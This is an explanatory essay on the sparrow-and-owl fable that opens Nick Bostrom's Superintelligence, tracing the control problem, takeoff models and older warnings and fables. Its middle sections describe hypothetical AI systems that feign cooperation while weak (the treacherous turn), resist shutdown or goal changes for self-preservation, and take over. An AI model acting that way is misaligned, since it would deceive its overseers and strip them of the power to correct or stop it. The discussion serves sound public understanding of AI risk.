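# The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows: the owl-egg story that opens Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

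## The text of the fable and the book it opens

"The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows" is a one-page story by the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom. It opens *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on what might happen if machines came to think better than people do. In the story, a flock of sparrows sets out to find a young owl and raise it as a helper, although no sparrow knows how to tame an owl. The sparrows stand for humanity and the owl for the machine. Oxford University Press, which published the book, also put the story on its blog in August 2014 under the same title. The post opened with the question of what would follow if people built machines with more general intelligence than their own, which made the owl's meaning clear.

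### The story

It is nest-building season, and the sparrows are sitting in the evening light after days of hard work. One remarks how small and weak they all are and how easy life would be if an owl helped them build. Another adds that the owl could look after their old and their young. A third wants it to give them advice and watch for the neighborhood cat.

Pastus, the elder of the flock, then proposes sending scouts in every direction to look for an abandoned owlet, or perhaps an egg. He thinks it could be the best thing that has ever happened to them, at least since the "Pavilion of Unlimited Grain" opened in a nearby backyard. The sparrows are overjoyed.

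Only Scronkfinkle objects. He says that the owl will surely be their undoing, and asks whether they should think about how to domesticate and tame owls before they let one live among them. Pastus replies that taming an owl would be very hard, but that finding an egg will be hard enough, so the flock should start there and consider taming once it has raised its owl. Scronkfinkle cries out that the plan has a flaw, but the flock has already taken off.

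Two or three sparrows stay behind and try to work out how to tame an owl. They soon find that Pastus was right about the difficulty, which is made worse by having no owl to practice on. They carry on as well as they can, afraid that the others will come back with an egg too soon. The blog version ends here. In the book, Bostrom adds a dedication and one more sentence, in which he declines to tell the outcome.

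### The wording

The story runs to only about 360 words on the blog, but a retelling still loses much of it. An owl is just Pastus's first preference. He says a crow chick "might also do", "or a baby weasel". The flock wants something stronger than a sparrow, which need not be an owl or even a bird, and will take what the scouts can find. Bostrom's second chapter is titled "Paths to superintelligence", and besides artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense, the book covers whole brain emulation (copying a human brain into a computer) and the biological enhancement of human minds. The crow and the weasel fit that chapter rather well, though Bostrom doesn't draw this link in the story.

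The wishes grow as the sparrows talk. The first sparrow wants an owl to help with a chore, the second wants it to look after the flock's dependants, and the third wants it to advise and guard everyone, which leaves little of importance outside its reach. The first sparrow speaks of an owl "who" could help, but the second says "we could use it", and no one calls the owl "who" again.

None of the birds mentions that owls eat sparrows. The only predator they worry about is the cat, and they want the owl to protect them from it. Bostrom leaves readers to recall that the owl is a predator too, but Douthat implies it in *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, a newspaper column that starts from the fable, when he says the owl is to look out for "other predators". Scronkfinkle speaks only of "our undoing" and does not say what form it would take, so it could be something other than being eaten.

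Bostrom introduces Scronkfinkle as "a one-eyed sparrow with a fretful temperament", and a flock in high spirits could easily put his warning down to nerves. He begins by predicting ruin without qualification, but he does not demand that the flock give up the search. He asks only that it give some thought to taming first. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom's career, combines the two remarks and has Scronkfinkle warn that the plan would be ruinous without an attempt to master owl-taming. That is probably the fairest reading of what he means, although he never states that condition himself.

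Scronkfinkle never gets to explain the flaw he sees in the plan, because the others have left, so the reader has to work it out. Bostrom also does not say that Scronkfinkle is among the two or three birds who stay behind, though most readers will assume he is, and it would be odd if he were not.

Most of the story is mock-heroic, with Bostrom writing about sparrows in the manner of an epic. He uses "Quoth he" and "Replied Pastus", gives the flock an "elder-bird", and calls what is evidently a bird feeder a pavilion. Then the language shifts to that of offices and grant applications. The flock leaves to start "implementing the directives" of its leader, and the birds who remain regret "the absence of an actual owl to practice on". In the last line of the story proper, they are hoping for a solution to "the control problem". This is a technical term from the book and the title of its ninth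 chapter, so the fable refers openly to the book's subject just before it ends.

### Three terms from the book

The owl stands for a *superintelligence*. Bostrom's working definition is any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The interviewer Fitch quoted this definition back to him in *Letter from Utopia*. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because its superiority covers only one domain. Bostrom told Fitch that a machine able to do everything people do, only much faster, would already be enough to reshape the world. He also said that "cognitive performance" includes understanding what other people think and are trying to do. It does not include caring about them. Even a human can understand others without caring about them, he said, and he gave the example of a psychopath who reads other minds well, is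 unmoved by their pain and uses the understanding to manipulate them. An owl might likewise know exactly what every sparrow wanted and have no inclination to provide it.

The owl is an imperfect stand-in for a superintelligent mind. The sparrows complain of being small and weak, and most of what they want from the owl requires size or strength. Only their request for advice concerns its intelligence. The book, however, treats intelligence as more important than strength. Humans rule over other animals because they have cleverer brains, even though the animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. A reader who sees the owl only as a big bird with talons will miss this, and Bostrom relies partly on the owl's reputation for wisdom to convey it.

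The *control problem* is how to control what a superintelligence would do. Agar's *Don't worry about superintelligence* takes the definition from Bostrom and reports his view that people desperately need a solution, although Agar is much less alarmed. Bostrom divides the solutions into two families. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by keeping it in a sealed environment or withholding information from it. Motivation selection shapes its goals. Bostrom told Fitch that he would put his main effort into motivation selection and treat capability control as an extra precaution, because a system on its makers' side would remain safe even if it escaped its box or discovered their secrets. The fable also leans toward motivation selection, since Scronkfinkle talks of taming and domestication and no sparrow suggests a cage.

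An *existential catastrophe* is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, so people could survive one. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a formal reconstruction of the book's argument, defines the term more narrowly as the extinction of human civilization. In a 2014 interview with Alex, a writer who profiled him for the magazine of the Soho House clubs, Bostrom said that all-out thermonuclear war would not qualify. He said that current models suggested mass starvation, but also pockets of survivors in temperate regions who might repopulate the earth.

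### The book and its author

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the fate of humans would depend on machines that surpassed them in general intelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He expects progress in AI to produce minds that can improve their own thinking. Each improved version could then make the next improvement, and this "intelligence explosion" would soon produce a superintelligence. In Betz's reconstruction, such a system would have the means to bring any resource on earth under its control, including people. Its intelligence would not determine its goals (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis), so nobody could count on it to be benevolent. Existential catastrophe is therefore a plausible default outcome. Humans' one advantage is that they make the first move, and Bostrom wants them to use it to solve the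 control problem before a superintelligence exists.

That last step explains why Bostrom needed the sparrows as well as the gorillas. Gorillas played no part in the rise of humans, who now decide their fate, but the sparrows can still choose whether to bring an owl into the nest, and the fable ends before they lose that choice.

In 2014, Bostrom was 41 and a professor in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with a background in physics, computational neuroscience, mathematical logic and philosophy. According to Oxford University Press's catalogue, he was also the founding director of the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology and the better-known Future of Humanity Institute. The institute dated from 2005, when the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which went to Bostrom for work on what he called big-picture questions. It closed in April 2024.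 According to Ough, Bostrom had set out to write a book about catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on artificial intelligence grew until it took over the project, which became *Superintelligence*.

The book went on sale in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*), so the blog extract appeared between the two releases. The first edition has 328 numbered pages and fifteen chapters, from "Past developments and present capabilities" to "Crunch time". The fable comes before the preface, so readers meet Scronkfinkle before any definition, argument or statement of the book's subject.

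Bostrom later described three aims for the book to Fitch. He wanted to draw attention to the possibility that success in AI would be the most important event in human history and might carry an existential risk. He wanted to break the control problem into smaller pieces so that researchers could find specific projects to take up. He also wanted to give a fuller picture of the future to people deciding where to direct scarce research effort. The fable can help with the first aim but does very little for the other two, because the birds who stay behind have no method for solving their problem. Bostrom's own method, as far as he had one, is in the chapters.

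A fable is a slightly surprising choice for Bostrom. In the same interview he complained of a "good-story bias": people see so many films and novels in which relatable characters face one challenge after another that they come to think such futures likely, and they give too little weight to futures that would make a dull plot. The sparrow fable has the makings of a good story, with a leader, a dissenter and a quarrel. Yet he has written other fables, including one about a dragon that eats thousands of people every day, and he told Fitch that they "arrive intuitively" and reflect his model of the world. Given his complaint, it seems safest to read the sparrows as a picture of a decision rather than a forecast of events.

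The fable also explains the owl on the book's cover. Ough calls the bird "beady-eyed" and confirms that it refers to the story, a connection buyers cannot make until they open the book. Bostrom may have drawn the owl himself. Alex says he did, in an introduction to his 2014 profile written for its republication ten years later, but he mentions it only in passing while recalling looking at Bostrom's poetry and art, and does not say how he knows.

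## Why the fable says taming must come first

### Warnings before 2014

Scronkfinkle's worry was more than sixty years old when Bostrom wrote the fable. Alan Turing (1951), one of the founders of computer science, raised a version of it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He said that thinking machines would soon surpass "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could become smarter by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had imagined in his novel *Erewhon*. Turing gave more attention to intellectuals' fear of losing their jobs than to this prospect, and he offered no way to control the machines.

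The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought more than jobs was at stake. He wrote that once people had a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, and they could hand every problem of science and technology over to machines. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good wrote that the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how to do it. This is what Bostrom calls motivation selection, and it corresponds to taming in the fable.

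Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He compared the problem to ancient slavery, in which owners wanted a slave to be intelligent enough to be useful but also subservient. He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up controlling his master. The sparrows want the same difficult combination, an owl wise enough to advise them and docile enough to mind their young.

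Wiener's evidence came from checkers. A program of the time could study its past games and adjust the weight it gave to different features of the board, and after ten to twenty hours of this it could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that such machines had already escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. That is a strong claim, since a program that wins at checkers has no power over anyone once the game ends. But the program does refute the idea that a machine can do only what its maker already knows how to do, which was a common reason for not worrying.

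In a later paper, Good (1966) defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and people would never need to invent anything else. Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo remarked that discussions of the subject rarely omit this passage, but its article first quotes the passage with an ellipsis in place of the condition. Bostrom also left out the condition in *Artificial intelligence*, a *Financial Times* interview with Thornhill (2016), when he spoke of "the last invention humans will ever need to make".

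Good's condition was that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it, so it would have to be docile before anyone had a method for making it docile. He also opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In the fable's terms, he would have the sparrows get the owl soon and learn about taming from it, which is closer to Pastus's position than to Scronkfinkle's.

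By the late 1990s Bostrom also worried that the search would go ahead whether or not anyone had learned to tame owls. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), he was fairly confident that people would choose to build a superintelligence once they could. Every step along the way brings benefits, such as better medicines, entertainment or relief from dull and dangerous work, and armies want the technology as well, so opponents have no "natural stopping point" to defend. He allowed that strong opposition might form once machines approached human level and began to look like a threat to the species, but he doubted that it would win. Profit, curiosity, ideology and the desire for what such minds could do might well be too strong for a ban, and some people would not mind if machines gradually replaced humans. He concluded that such minds would "probably be created nevertheless",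 even without any guarantee of safety.

If the flock is going to look for an egg whatever Scronkfinkle says, he gains little by asking it to stay home, and he does better to argue about what it should do first.

### Oppenheimer, Hinton and the scouts

Bostrom included curiosity in his list of forces. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said that when people come across something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about the consequences only after they have made it work. Pastus's plan follows the same order, with the owl first and the taming later.

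In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) recalled Oppenheimer's words while describing a meeting that year at the Royal Society in London. Bostrom told a hall full of AI researchers that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity, then pressed them to consider the danger of building it without regard to its ethical design. A man in the audience objected that people cannot control even basic computer worms, and that they would have to work with a future AI, or for it, rather than contain it. Bostrom replied that he was a little frustrated because people tended to think either that control was hopeless or that it would happen automatically, and either way concluded that they need not make any effort now.

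Pastus thinks taming is very hard but not hopeless, yet he makes no effort now because he has put it second on the list. The fable thus covers a reason for doing nothing that Bostrom's reply at the Royal Society left out. It may be the most respectable reason, since it looks so much like ordinary planning.

As the meeting wound down, Bostrom talked with Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked at Google and had been a central figure for decades in deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. At the time, Hinton did not expect researchers to achieve AI before 2070. He put himself in the hopeless camp because he thought political systems would use the technology to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

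Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents, and said that less intelligent things did not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. He made an exception for a baby and its mother, which he attributed to "biological hardwiring". This exception rather supports Scronkfinkle's view that taming must come first. The baby can control its mother because she already cares about it, not because it can overpower or confine her, and evolution hardwired that care long before the baby was born.

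One remark over drinks is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, and Hinton said he feared governments more than AI itself. But he had plainly thought about the danger, and he continued his research. Demis Hassabis, the chief founder of the AI company DeepMind, described its mission to the same audience as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, use it to solve everything else." If "everything else" includes the control problem, this is also Pastus's order. The founders did, however, make some provision in advance by requiring an ethics board, when they sold DeepMind to Google, to oversee the research as it drew closer to its goal.

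### The premise Pastus leaves out

Pastus speaks only a few sentences in reply to Scronkfinkle, but they contain an argument:

1. Taming an owl is very hard.
2. Finding an owl egg is hard too.
3. The flock needs an egg in any case, because a method for taming owls is no use without an owl.
4. Therefore the flock should find an egg first, and think about taming once it has raised the owl.

Pastus never says that the flock needs an egg in any case, but without some such assumption he would have no reason to begin with the egg rather than the taming.

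The argument has some merit, and people order most of their projects this way. Someone who wants to learn the cello gets one before studying the fingering. If she can't find one, she has wasted no time on exercises, and if the lessons go badly, the cello sits in a corner and does no harm. Pastus is also right that work on taming would be wasted if the scouts came home without an egg.

An owl will not stand in a corner. The plan works only if the flock keeps the power to act after the owl has grown, so that it can still tame the bird or, failing that, get rid of it. Pastus takes this for granted, and it is surely the flaw that Scronkfinkle has no time to explain. His own argument, filled out, would go something like this:

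1. A grown owl is much stronger than the whole flock.
2. An owl that nobody has tamed may well destroy the flock, and raising it from an egg does not rule this out.
3. Once such an owl has grown, the flock can neither tame it nor drive it away.
4. The flock can decide not to raise an owl, but only before it has done so.
5. Therefore the flock should not raise an owl until it knows how to tame one.

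The two birds disagree about whether the sparrows could correct the mistake after bringing home an untamed owl. They can agree about how hard it is to find an egg and to tame an owl. They can even agree about how likely an untamed owl is to be dangerous, because a dangerous owl that the flock could still send away would be only a setback.

Wiener had attacked Pastus's assumption in 1960. Many people, he wrote, believed that a machine "must remain continually subject to man" because they could interfere with it or change its policy at any time, and he thought they should give up this belief entirely. A machine may act faster than its makers can understand what it is doing, and then their criticism comes after the damage is done. The machine need not be clever or hostile for this to happen. Wiener compared the makers to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. A brake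 doesn't help a driver who learns too late that he should use it. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory owner sets his plant to produce as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

### Whether the flock could still act

Bostrom goes further than Wiener, because he expects the machine to resist. In the preface to *Superintelligence* he writes that people will probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the book, lists the intermediate aims that Bostrom expects in systems with all sorts of final goals. They include self-preservation, keeping the goals the system already has, and getting more resources. Even a machine with a dull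 final goal would achieve less of it if someone switched the machine off or gave it a different goal, so it would have reason to prevent either, without any spite. If Bostrom is right, taming gets harder with time, because a grown owl has a reason to fight anyone who tries to change it. Pastus has assumed that it will be as hard next year as it is today.

Pastus could reply that the flock will watch the owl as it grows and throw it out of the nest at the first sign of trouble, while it is still small. Bostrom's answer, in chapter 8, is the *treacherous turn*. A system behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to shape the world according to its own goals. *Treacherous Turn*, an online entry on the idea, explains why. A weak agent gets more by cooperating and trading than by fighting, so it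 may appear to care about other people's interests. Past a certain level of ability, and without any change in its goals, it can take what it wants by force and resist operators who try to shut it down or alter those goals.

On this account, the flock can learn very little from good behavior. Suppose a tame chick always behaves well, and so does an untamed chick that understands its position. A year of good behavior is then equally likely from either bird, so it should not change the sparrows' opinion, and neither should ten years. They learn more if the untamed chick sometimes gives itself away. If it had a one-in-ten chance of visibly slipping each year, ten years without a slip would nearly triple the odds that the owl is tame. So it matters a great deal how well a young owl can hide what it is, and that depends partly on what the sparrows could learn by practising on one.

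Bostrom adds that people might reach the turn after a long record of success. He imagines decades in which driverless vehicles and other machines cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, and everyone learns that smarter machines are safer, which is true of every case they have seen. He summarizes the problem as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The turn could also happen without deceit, so even a sincerely friendly owlet could grow up to be dangerous. A machine with the goal of making its sponsor happy might at first do so by being useful, because it knows no better way, and later discover that it could produce more happiness by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

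The flock might also run out of time. In chapter 4 Bostrom considers the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence. He calls it slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it is over in minutes, hours or days. His model of it is simple:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality) and R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. At first only the human researchers supply effort. Once the machine is good at AI research, it also contributes, and its contribution grows as it improves. Benthall writes this as O = αI + β, where αI is the machine's contribution and β is the researchers'. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and each doubling eventually takes the same amount of time. If R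 falls, growth is faster still.

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom gave more concrete reasons to expect machines to improve quickly. A machine with human abilities would think twice as fast on hardware twice as fast, even if nobody improved its software. Machines might also copy skills from one another. Once one became a leading expert in a field, others could load what it had learned and immediately perform at the same level, whereas every human expert has to start from childhood.

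Benthall accepts much of this model but rejects its conclusion. He argues that recalcitrance may rise as the system improves, because it will make the easy discoveries first and the rest will be harder to find. If recalcitrance also increases linearly with intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate and there is no explosion. He then turns to prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose better assumptions before it has seen any data. To get much better, it needs new hardware and new data from the outside world.

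This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a machine could become superintelligent in an afternoon by thinking alone, but Benthall himself says it is not decisive. It leaves open how hard it is to get hardware and data, and a machine that already had some money or influence might get plenty of both. Even if he is right about speed, that does not save Pastus's plan. A slow takeoff gives the flock years in which to act, but the sparrows will use those years only if they know something is wrong, and an owl capable of a treacherous turn would hide it from them. In a fast takeoff the owl does not need to deceive anyone. Pastus's plan therefore needs a slow takeoff and either an owl that is bad at deception or a flock that keeps working on taming while the owl seems friendly.

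The argument shows only that taming must come before the flock loses the power to act, which might be years after the egg hatches. But nobody can know in advance when that will happen, and on Bostrom's account the sparrows might not notice when it does. The egg's arrival is the last moment the sparrows can be sure they are still in charge, so a cautious flock would treat it as the deadline.

Pastus could put off the taming until the scouts were close to an egg only if the sparrows knew they were close. Thornhill reports an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard worked out in principle how to do it. When *Superintelligence* appeared, the prediction was that AI would need about ten years to beat the best human player of the board game Go, and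 it took two. Bostrom told Thornhill that it would be terrible to find ourselves on the brink of human-level machines and realize it was too late to ensure we kept control.

### From the fable to advice

Scronkfinkle asks for some thought about taming but does not say how much of the flock's effort should go into it. Bostrom gives more general advice in chapter 14. He conjectures, much as he predicted in 1998, that unless research more or less stops, people will eventually develop every important capability that technology can provide. If so, trying to block a dangerous technology forever is probably futile, but people may still be able to influence when it arrives and how prepared they are. Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* is that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of existential catastrophe, and speed up beneficial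 ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies.

It can therefore be worth hurrying or delaying a technology so that it arrives before or after another. In the fable, speeding up the protective technology means more birds working on taming, and slowing down the dangerous one means sending fewer scouts or sending them later. Only the two or three sparrows who stay behind work on taming, and nobody slows the search. The aim is still to have an owl. The Oxford Martin School's announcement of the book (2014) called what Bostrom hopes to achieve a "controlled detonation", which fits an author who wants the intelligence explosion to happen under conditions that people can survive.

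It is less clear how much Bostrom wanted to slow AI development. Agar, in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, reads him as urging delay and objects that fear of a very improbable disaster should not hold up the benefits of AI. In conversation with Thornhill two years after the book came out, Bostrom emphasized taming. He wanted researchers to build up "the science of understanding how to predict and control advanced artificial agents", and he thought government regulation would be premature. He said that some of this work made sense whether the risk was 1 percent or 80 percent. That seems right for research, which costs little compared with what is at stake. It is less convincing for a long halt to the search, because the flock would go without an owl's help for all that time, and at 1 percent Agar's objection has some force.

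### A race between two rates

A small model makes the advice easier to judge. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from Bostrom.

Suppose the flock finds an egg at a constant rate e, and the birds who stay behind solve taming at a constant rate t. In any short stretch of time, the chances of a solution and of an egg are proportional to t and e. The odds that the solution arrives first are therefore t to e, a probability of t/(t + e). If finding an egg takes 20 years on average and solving taming takes 40, then e is 1/20 per year, t is 1/40 per year, and the probability that taming comes first is 1/3.

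If the sparrows halt the search for ten years, only taming can make progress during that time, and the chance that they solve it is 1 − exp(−10/40), or about 0.22. In the remaining 0.78 of cases, the scouts set off again and the earlier probability of 1/3 applies, which adds about 0.26. The total probability that taming comes first is about 0.48.

| What the flock does | Chance that taming comes first |
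|---|---|
| Carries on as it is | 0.33 |
| Doubles the rate of taming | 0.50 |
| Halves the rate of the search | 0.50 |
| Doubles both rates | 0.33 |
| Halts the search for ten years | 0.48 |

Doubling the rates of both searching and taming brings the egg sooner but does not change the odds that taming comes first. A general push for faster science therefore does not help the sparrows, which is why Bostrom's principle has to be differential. Halting the search for about eleven and a half years does as much good as doubling the rate of taming. Moving birds from the search to taming is better than changing either rate alone, because it changes both. Suppose three birds in a flock of thirty work on taming, the rest search, and each rate is proportional to the number of birds at work. If three more birds move from the search to taming, the rate of taming doubles, the search slows by a ninth,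 and the chance that taming comes first rises to 0.53.

Large improvements are hard to achieve, however. For taming to come first nine times in ten, the flock would have to work on it eighteen times as fast or halt the search for about 76 years.

The model can also represent Pastus's hope by keeping the owl small and harmless for ten years after the flock finds the egg, while the taming work continues. A solution then counts if it arrives no later than ten years after the egg. The formula is the same as for a halt of equal length, so the flock's chance is again 0.48. In a fast takeoff, the owl's childhood lasts only a few days and adds almost nothing to that chance. A treacherous turn also removes the benefit, because the sparrows decide that their charming owlet is already tame and stop working.

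These results depend on some strong assumptions. Because the rates are constant, a flock that has searched for thirty years is no closer to finding an egg than when it started, and taming research never builds on earlier work. The model treats the two jobs as independent, although practice on a young owl might speed up the taming. It includes no rival flocks and ignores any harm from delay. Every scout stops during a halt, and they all resume at their old pace afterwards. The model also assumes that owls can be tamed. If there is only an even chance of that, every figure in the table halves.

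The figures give the chance that taming comes first. This is not quite the chance that the sparrows survive, since an untamed owl could turn out to be friendly and a method of taming could fail when the birds tried it. Nobody knows the two averages, either. If they were reversed, with 20 years for taming and 40 for the egg, taming would come first with probability 2/3, and one flock in three would still bring home an owl it did not know how to tame.

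## The missing ending

### The sentence after the story

In the book, one more sentence follows the sparrows' fear that the egg will come too soon. Bostrom writes there that it "is not known" how the story ends, and he dedicates the book "to Scronkfinkle and his followers".

It is odd for Bostrom to say that the ending is not known, since he invented the birds and could have decided what happened to them. He writes like a chronicler whose records break off, which suits the mock-heroic style. But the sparrows stand for humanity, which had not built a superintelligence when the book came out in 2014. In the preface, which follows the fable, Bostrom thinks it somewhat likely that superintelligence will arrive this century, adds that "we don't know for sure", and leaves open whether people will succeed or fail in dealing with it. Any ending to the fable would have claimed more than that. Much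 like the sparrows who stayed behind, readers know that the search is under way but not how close it is to succeeding.

Bostrom sides with Scronkfinkle in the dedication, though he avoids taking a side in the plot. Scronkfinkle said the owl would "surely" be the flock's undoing, but Bostrom can hardly be endorsing that prediction, since he has just written that nobody knows the outcome. He must be endorsing the advice to think about taming first, which could be good advice even if the owl turned out to be harmless.

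Bostrom doesn't say in the story whether Scronkfinkle stays behind with the two or three birds who work on taming. But they are the only birds who could be the "followers" in the dedication, so it comes close to confirming that he leads them. The word may also include readers. Bostrom told Fitch he hoped the book would suggest research projects, and anyone who took one up could fairly be called a follower of Scronkfinkle.

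Bostrom is less partisan in the acknowledgments than in the fable. He thanks Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for more than a decade, but also Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, who were trying as hard as anyone to build advanced AI. The two groups in the fable part before Scronkfinkle can finish his objection, but their real counterparts were still talking to each other, and some people belonged to both.

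### Shorter versions

The extract that Oxford University Press put on its blog in August 2014 lacks this last sentence. It stops with the remaining sparrows "constantly fearing" the flock's return, so the story seems to end on a cliffhanger. Readers of the blog do not learn that Bostrom says he does not know the outcome, or that he sides with Scronkfinkle. Their only clue to whether the ending has been cut is the word "unfinished" in the title. The publisher probably cut the sentence because a dedication of "this book" makes little sense on a web page.

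Other readers have cut the fable short at different points. Riku Sayuj, reviewing Bostrom on the website Goodreads in October 2015, copied it out as far as "how the story ends" and put an ellipsis in place of the dedication. That version leaves the ending unknown but no longer shows which side Bostrom takes. A 2014 commentary on the website of the North Carolina public radio station WUNC ends the fable earlier, with sparrows setting out to look for an egg, and says there is "no real ending". It leaves out the birds who stay behind, and they are the only ones working on taming, so it also loses whatever hope the fable offers.

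### Older stories that do end

Stories about weak creatures taking in strong ones are much older than worries about AI, and they usually have an ending. In "The Kite and the Doves", a fable ascribed to Aesop and told in Latin verse by Phaedrus in the first century, a kite terrifies some doves with its attacks until they accept its offer to become their king and protector. It then eats them, as a king's privilege. In Walter of England's medieval version, the doves are at war with the kites and choose a hawk as their champion. The hawk kills many more of them than the war had, and Walter concludes that a remedy should not make a bad situation worse.

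The sparrows also turn to one predator for protection from another. But the doves are desperate and bargain with a grown kite that has already attacked them, while the sparrows are fairly comfortable and seek out a predator that has shown no interest in them. The sparrows have less excuse, although they also have more time to think and the chance to raise the bird themselves.

John Hawkesworth changed the story again in a political poem of 1741. In his version, the doves' own king, rather than an outsider, fights the kite. He prays to Jove for help, and Jove turns him into a bird of prey. He defeats the kite but becomes a worse tyrant than it was. No sparrow considers the danger of transforming one of their own, but it has a counterpart in Bostrom's book, where enhanced human minds are one possible route to superintelligence.

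"The Swallow and the Other Birds", another fable from the Aesopic tradition, has a lone warner like Scronkfinkle. In Jean de La Fontaine's 1668 version, a swallow sees a farmer sowing hemp, which people will make into nets, and tells the small birds to eat the seed. They laugh at her. When the hemp sprouts, she tells them to pull it up blade by blade, but they call her a prophet of doom and complain that the job would take a thousand workers. Once the hemp is ripe, she can only advise them to stay out of sight. They ignore this too, and many of them are captured.

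With each warning, the swallow asks more of the birds or offers them less, which is a better argument for starting early than anything Scronkfinkle has time to say. But her case is easier to make, because the birds have no use for hemp and she asks them only to take some trouble, while Scronkfinkle asks his flock to put off something it badly wants.

The closest parallel to Pastus's plan is in Aeschylus's tragedy *Agamemnon*, first performed in 458 BC. The chorus tells of a man who reared a lion cub in his house. The young cub was gentle, delighted children and old people, and fawned when it was hungry. Once grown, it showed the nature it had inherited from its parents and repaid its keepers by slaughtering their flocks and filling the house with blood. The chorus is comparing the cub to Helen, whom the Trojans welcomed and who brought them ruin.

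The children and the old are also the two groups that the second sparrow wants the owl to look after. This may well be a coincidence, and the likenesses are no evidence that Bostrom borrowed from these stories, since he mentions none of them beside his fable. The lion cub is still a useful comparison because the household does what Pastus proposes. It takes in a young predator, raises it with affection and finds that this did not make it safe. The cub deceives no one, since it is sincerely gentle until it grows up.

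All these storytellers have a character killed or captured, and they usually leave another alive to learn from it. In Phaedrus, one of the surviving doves says that they deserve their fate for trusting a robber with their lives. Such an ending would be awkward for Bostrom because if "we will only get one chance", as he writes in the preface, a flock that learned its lesson by being eaten would have no second chance to apply it. He would also have been assuming a disaster that he needed the rest of the book to argue for. A skeptic may answer that he gets most of the benefit of a bloody ending anyway, since readers know that owls eat small birds.

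Bostrom did finish an earlier fable, which Khatchadourian mentions, about a kingdom terrorized by a dragon. It makes the case for using medicine to defeat death. The people kill the dragon, the king laments that they did not start years sooner, and Bostrom spells out the moral afterwards. Aging already kills people, so he had no need to be tentative about the harm. When he writes about superintelligence, he tends to stop before the harm occurs. Khatchadourian quotes another passage from the book, in which people facing an intelligence explosion are "like small children playing with a bomb". They can hear it ticking faintly, but it has not gone off.

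### Endings the text allows

Nothing in the fable rules out any of the following endings.

| How the story might end | What this would imply about Pastus's plan |
|---|---|
| The scouts never find an egg | The plan did no harm, but nobody tested the disputed part of it |
| The birds who stayed behind solve taming in time | The plan worked because a few birds did not follow it |
| The owl comes first, and the flock tames it later | Pastus was right about the order |
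| The owl comes first and kills the sparrows | Scronkfinkle was right about the danger |
| The owl comes first and proves mild without taming | The flock was lucky, or untamed owls are safer than Scronkfinkle thought |
| Someone calls the flock back | The plan could still be stopped after the flock took off |

Pastus presumably expects the third ending, the only one in which he gets an owl and his reasoning proves right. It requires that the sparrows can still change a grown owl, or at least one old enough to practice on, which is what he and Scronkfinkle disagree about.

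The mild owl would make Pastus popular, but it would not show that he had chosen well. If four in five untamed owls kill their hosts, a flock that happens to get the fifth has still run an 80 percent risk. The outcome is some evidence about how dangerous untamed owls are. Suppose a sparrow considers two views equally likely: that four in five untamed owls are killers, or that only one in five is. A single owl that is truly mild should lower her confidence in the first view from 50 percent to 20 percent. But Pastus did not have that evidence when he sent out the scouts.

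She would also have to be sure that the owl was mild. An owl capable of a treacherous turn would seem mild too, so the fourth and fifth endings could look the same for years. In both, the owl would build nests and chase off the cat, and Pastus would seem wise. Bostrom could have stopped the story there and still truthfully written that nobody knows how it ends.

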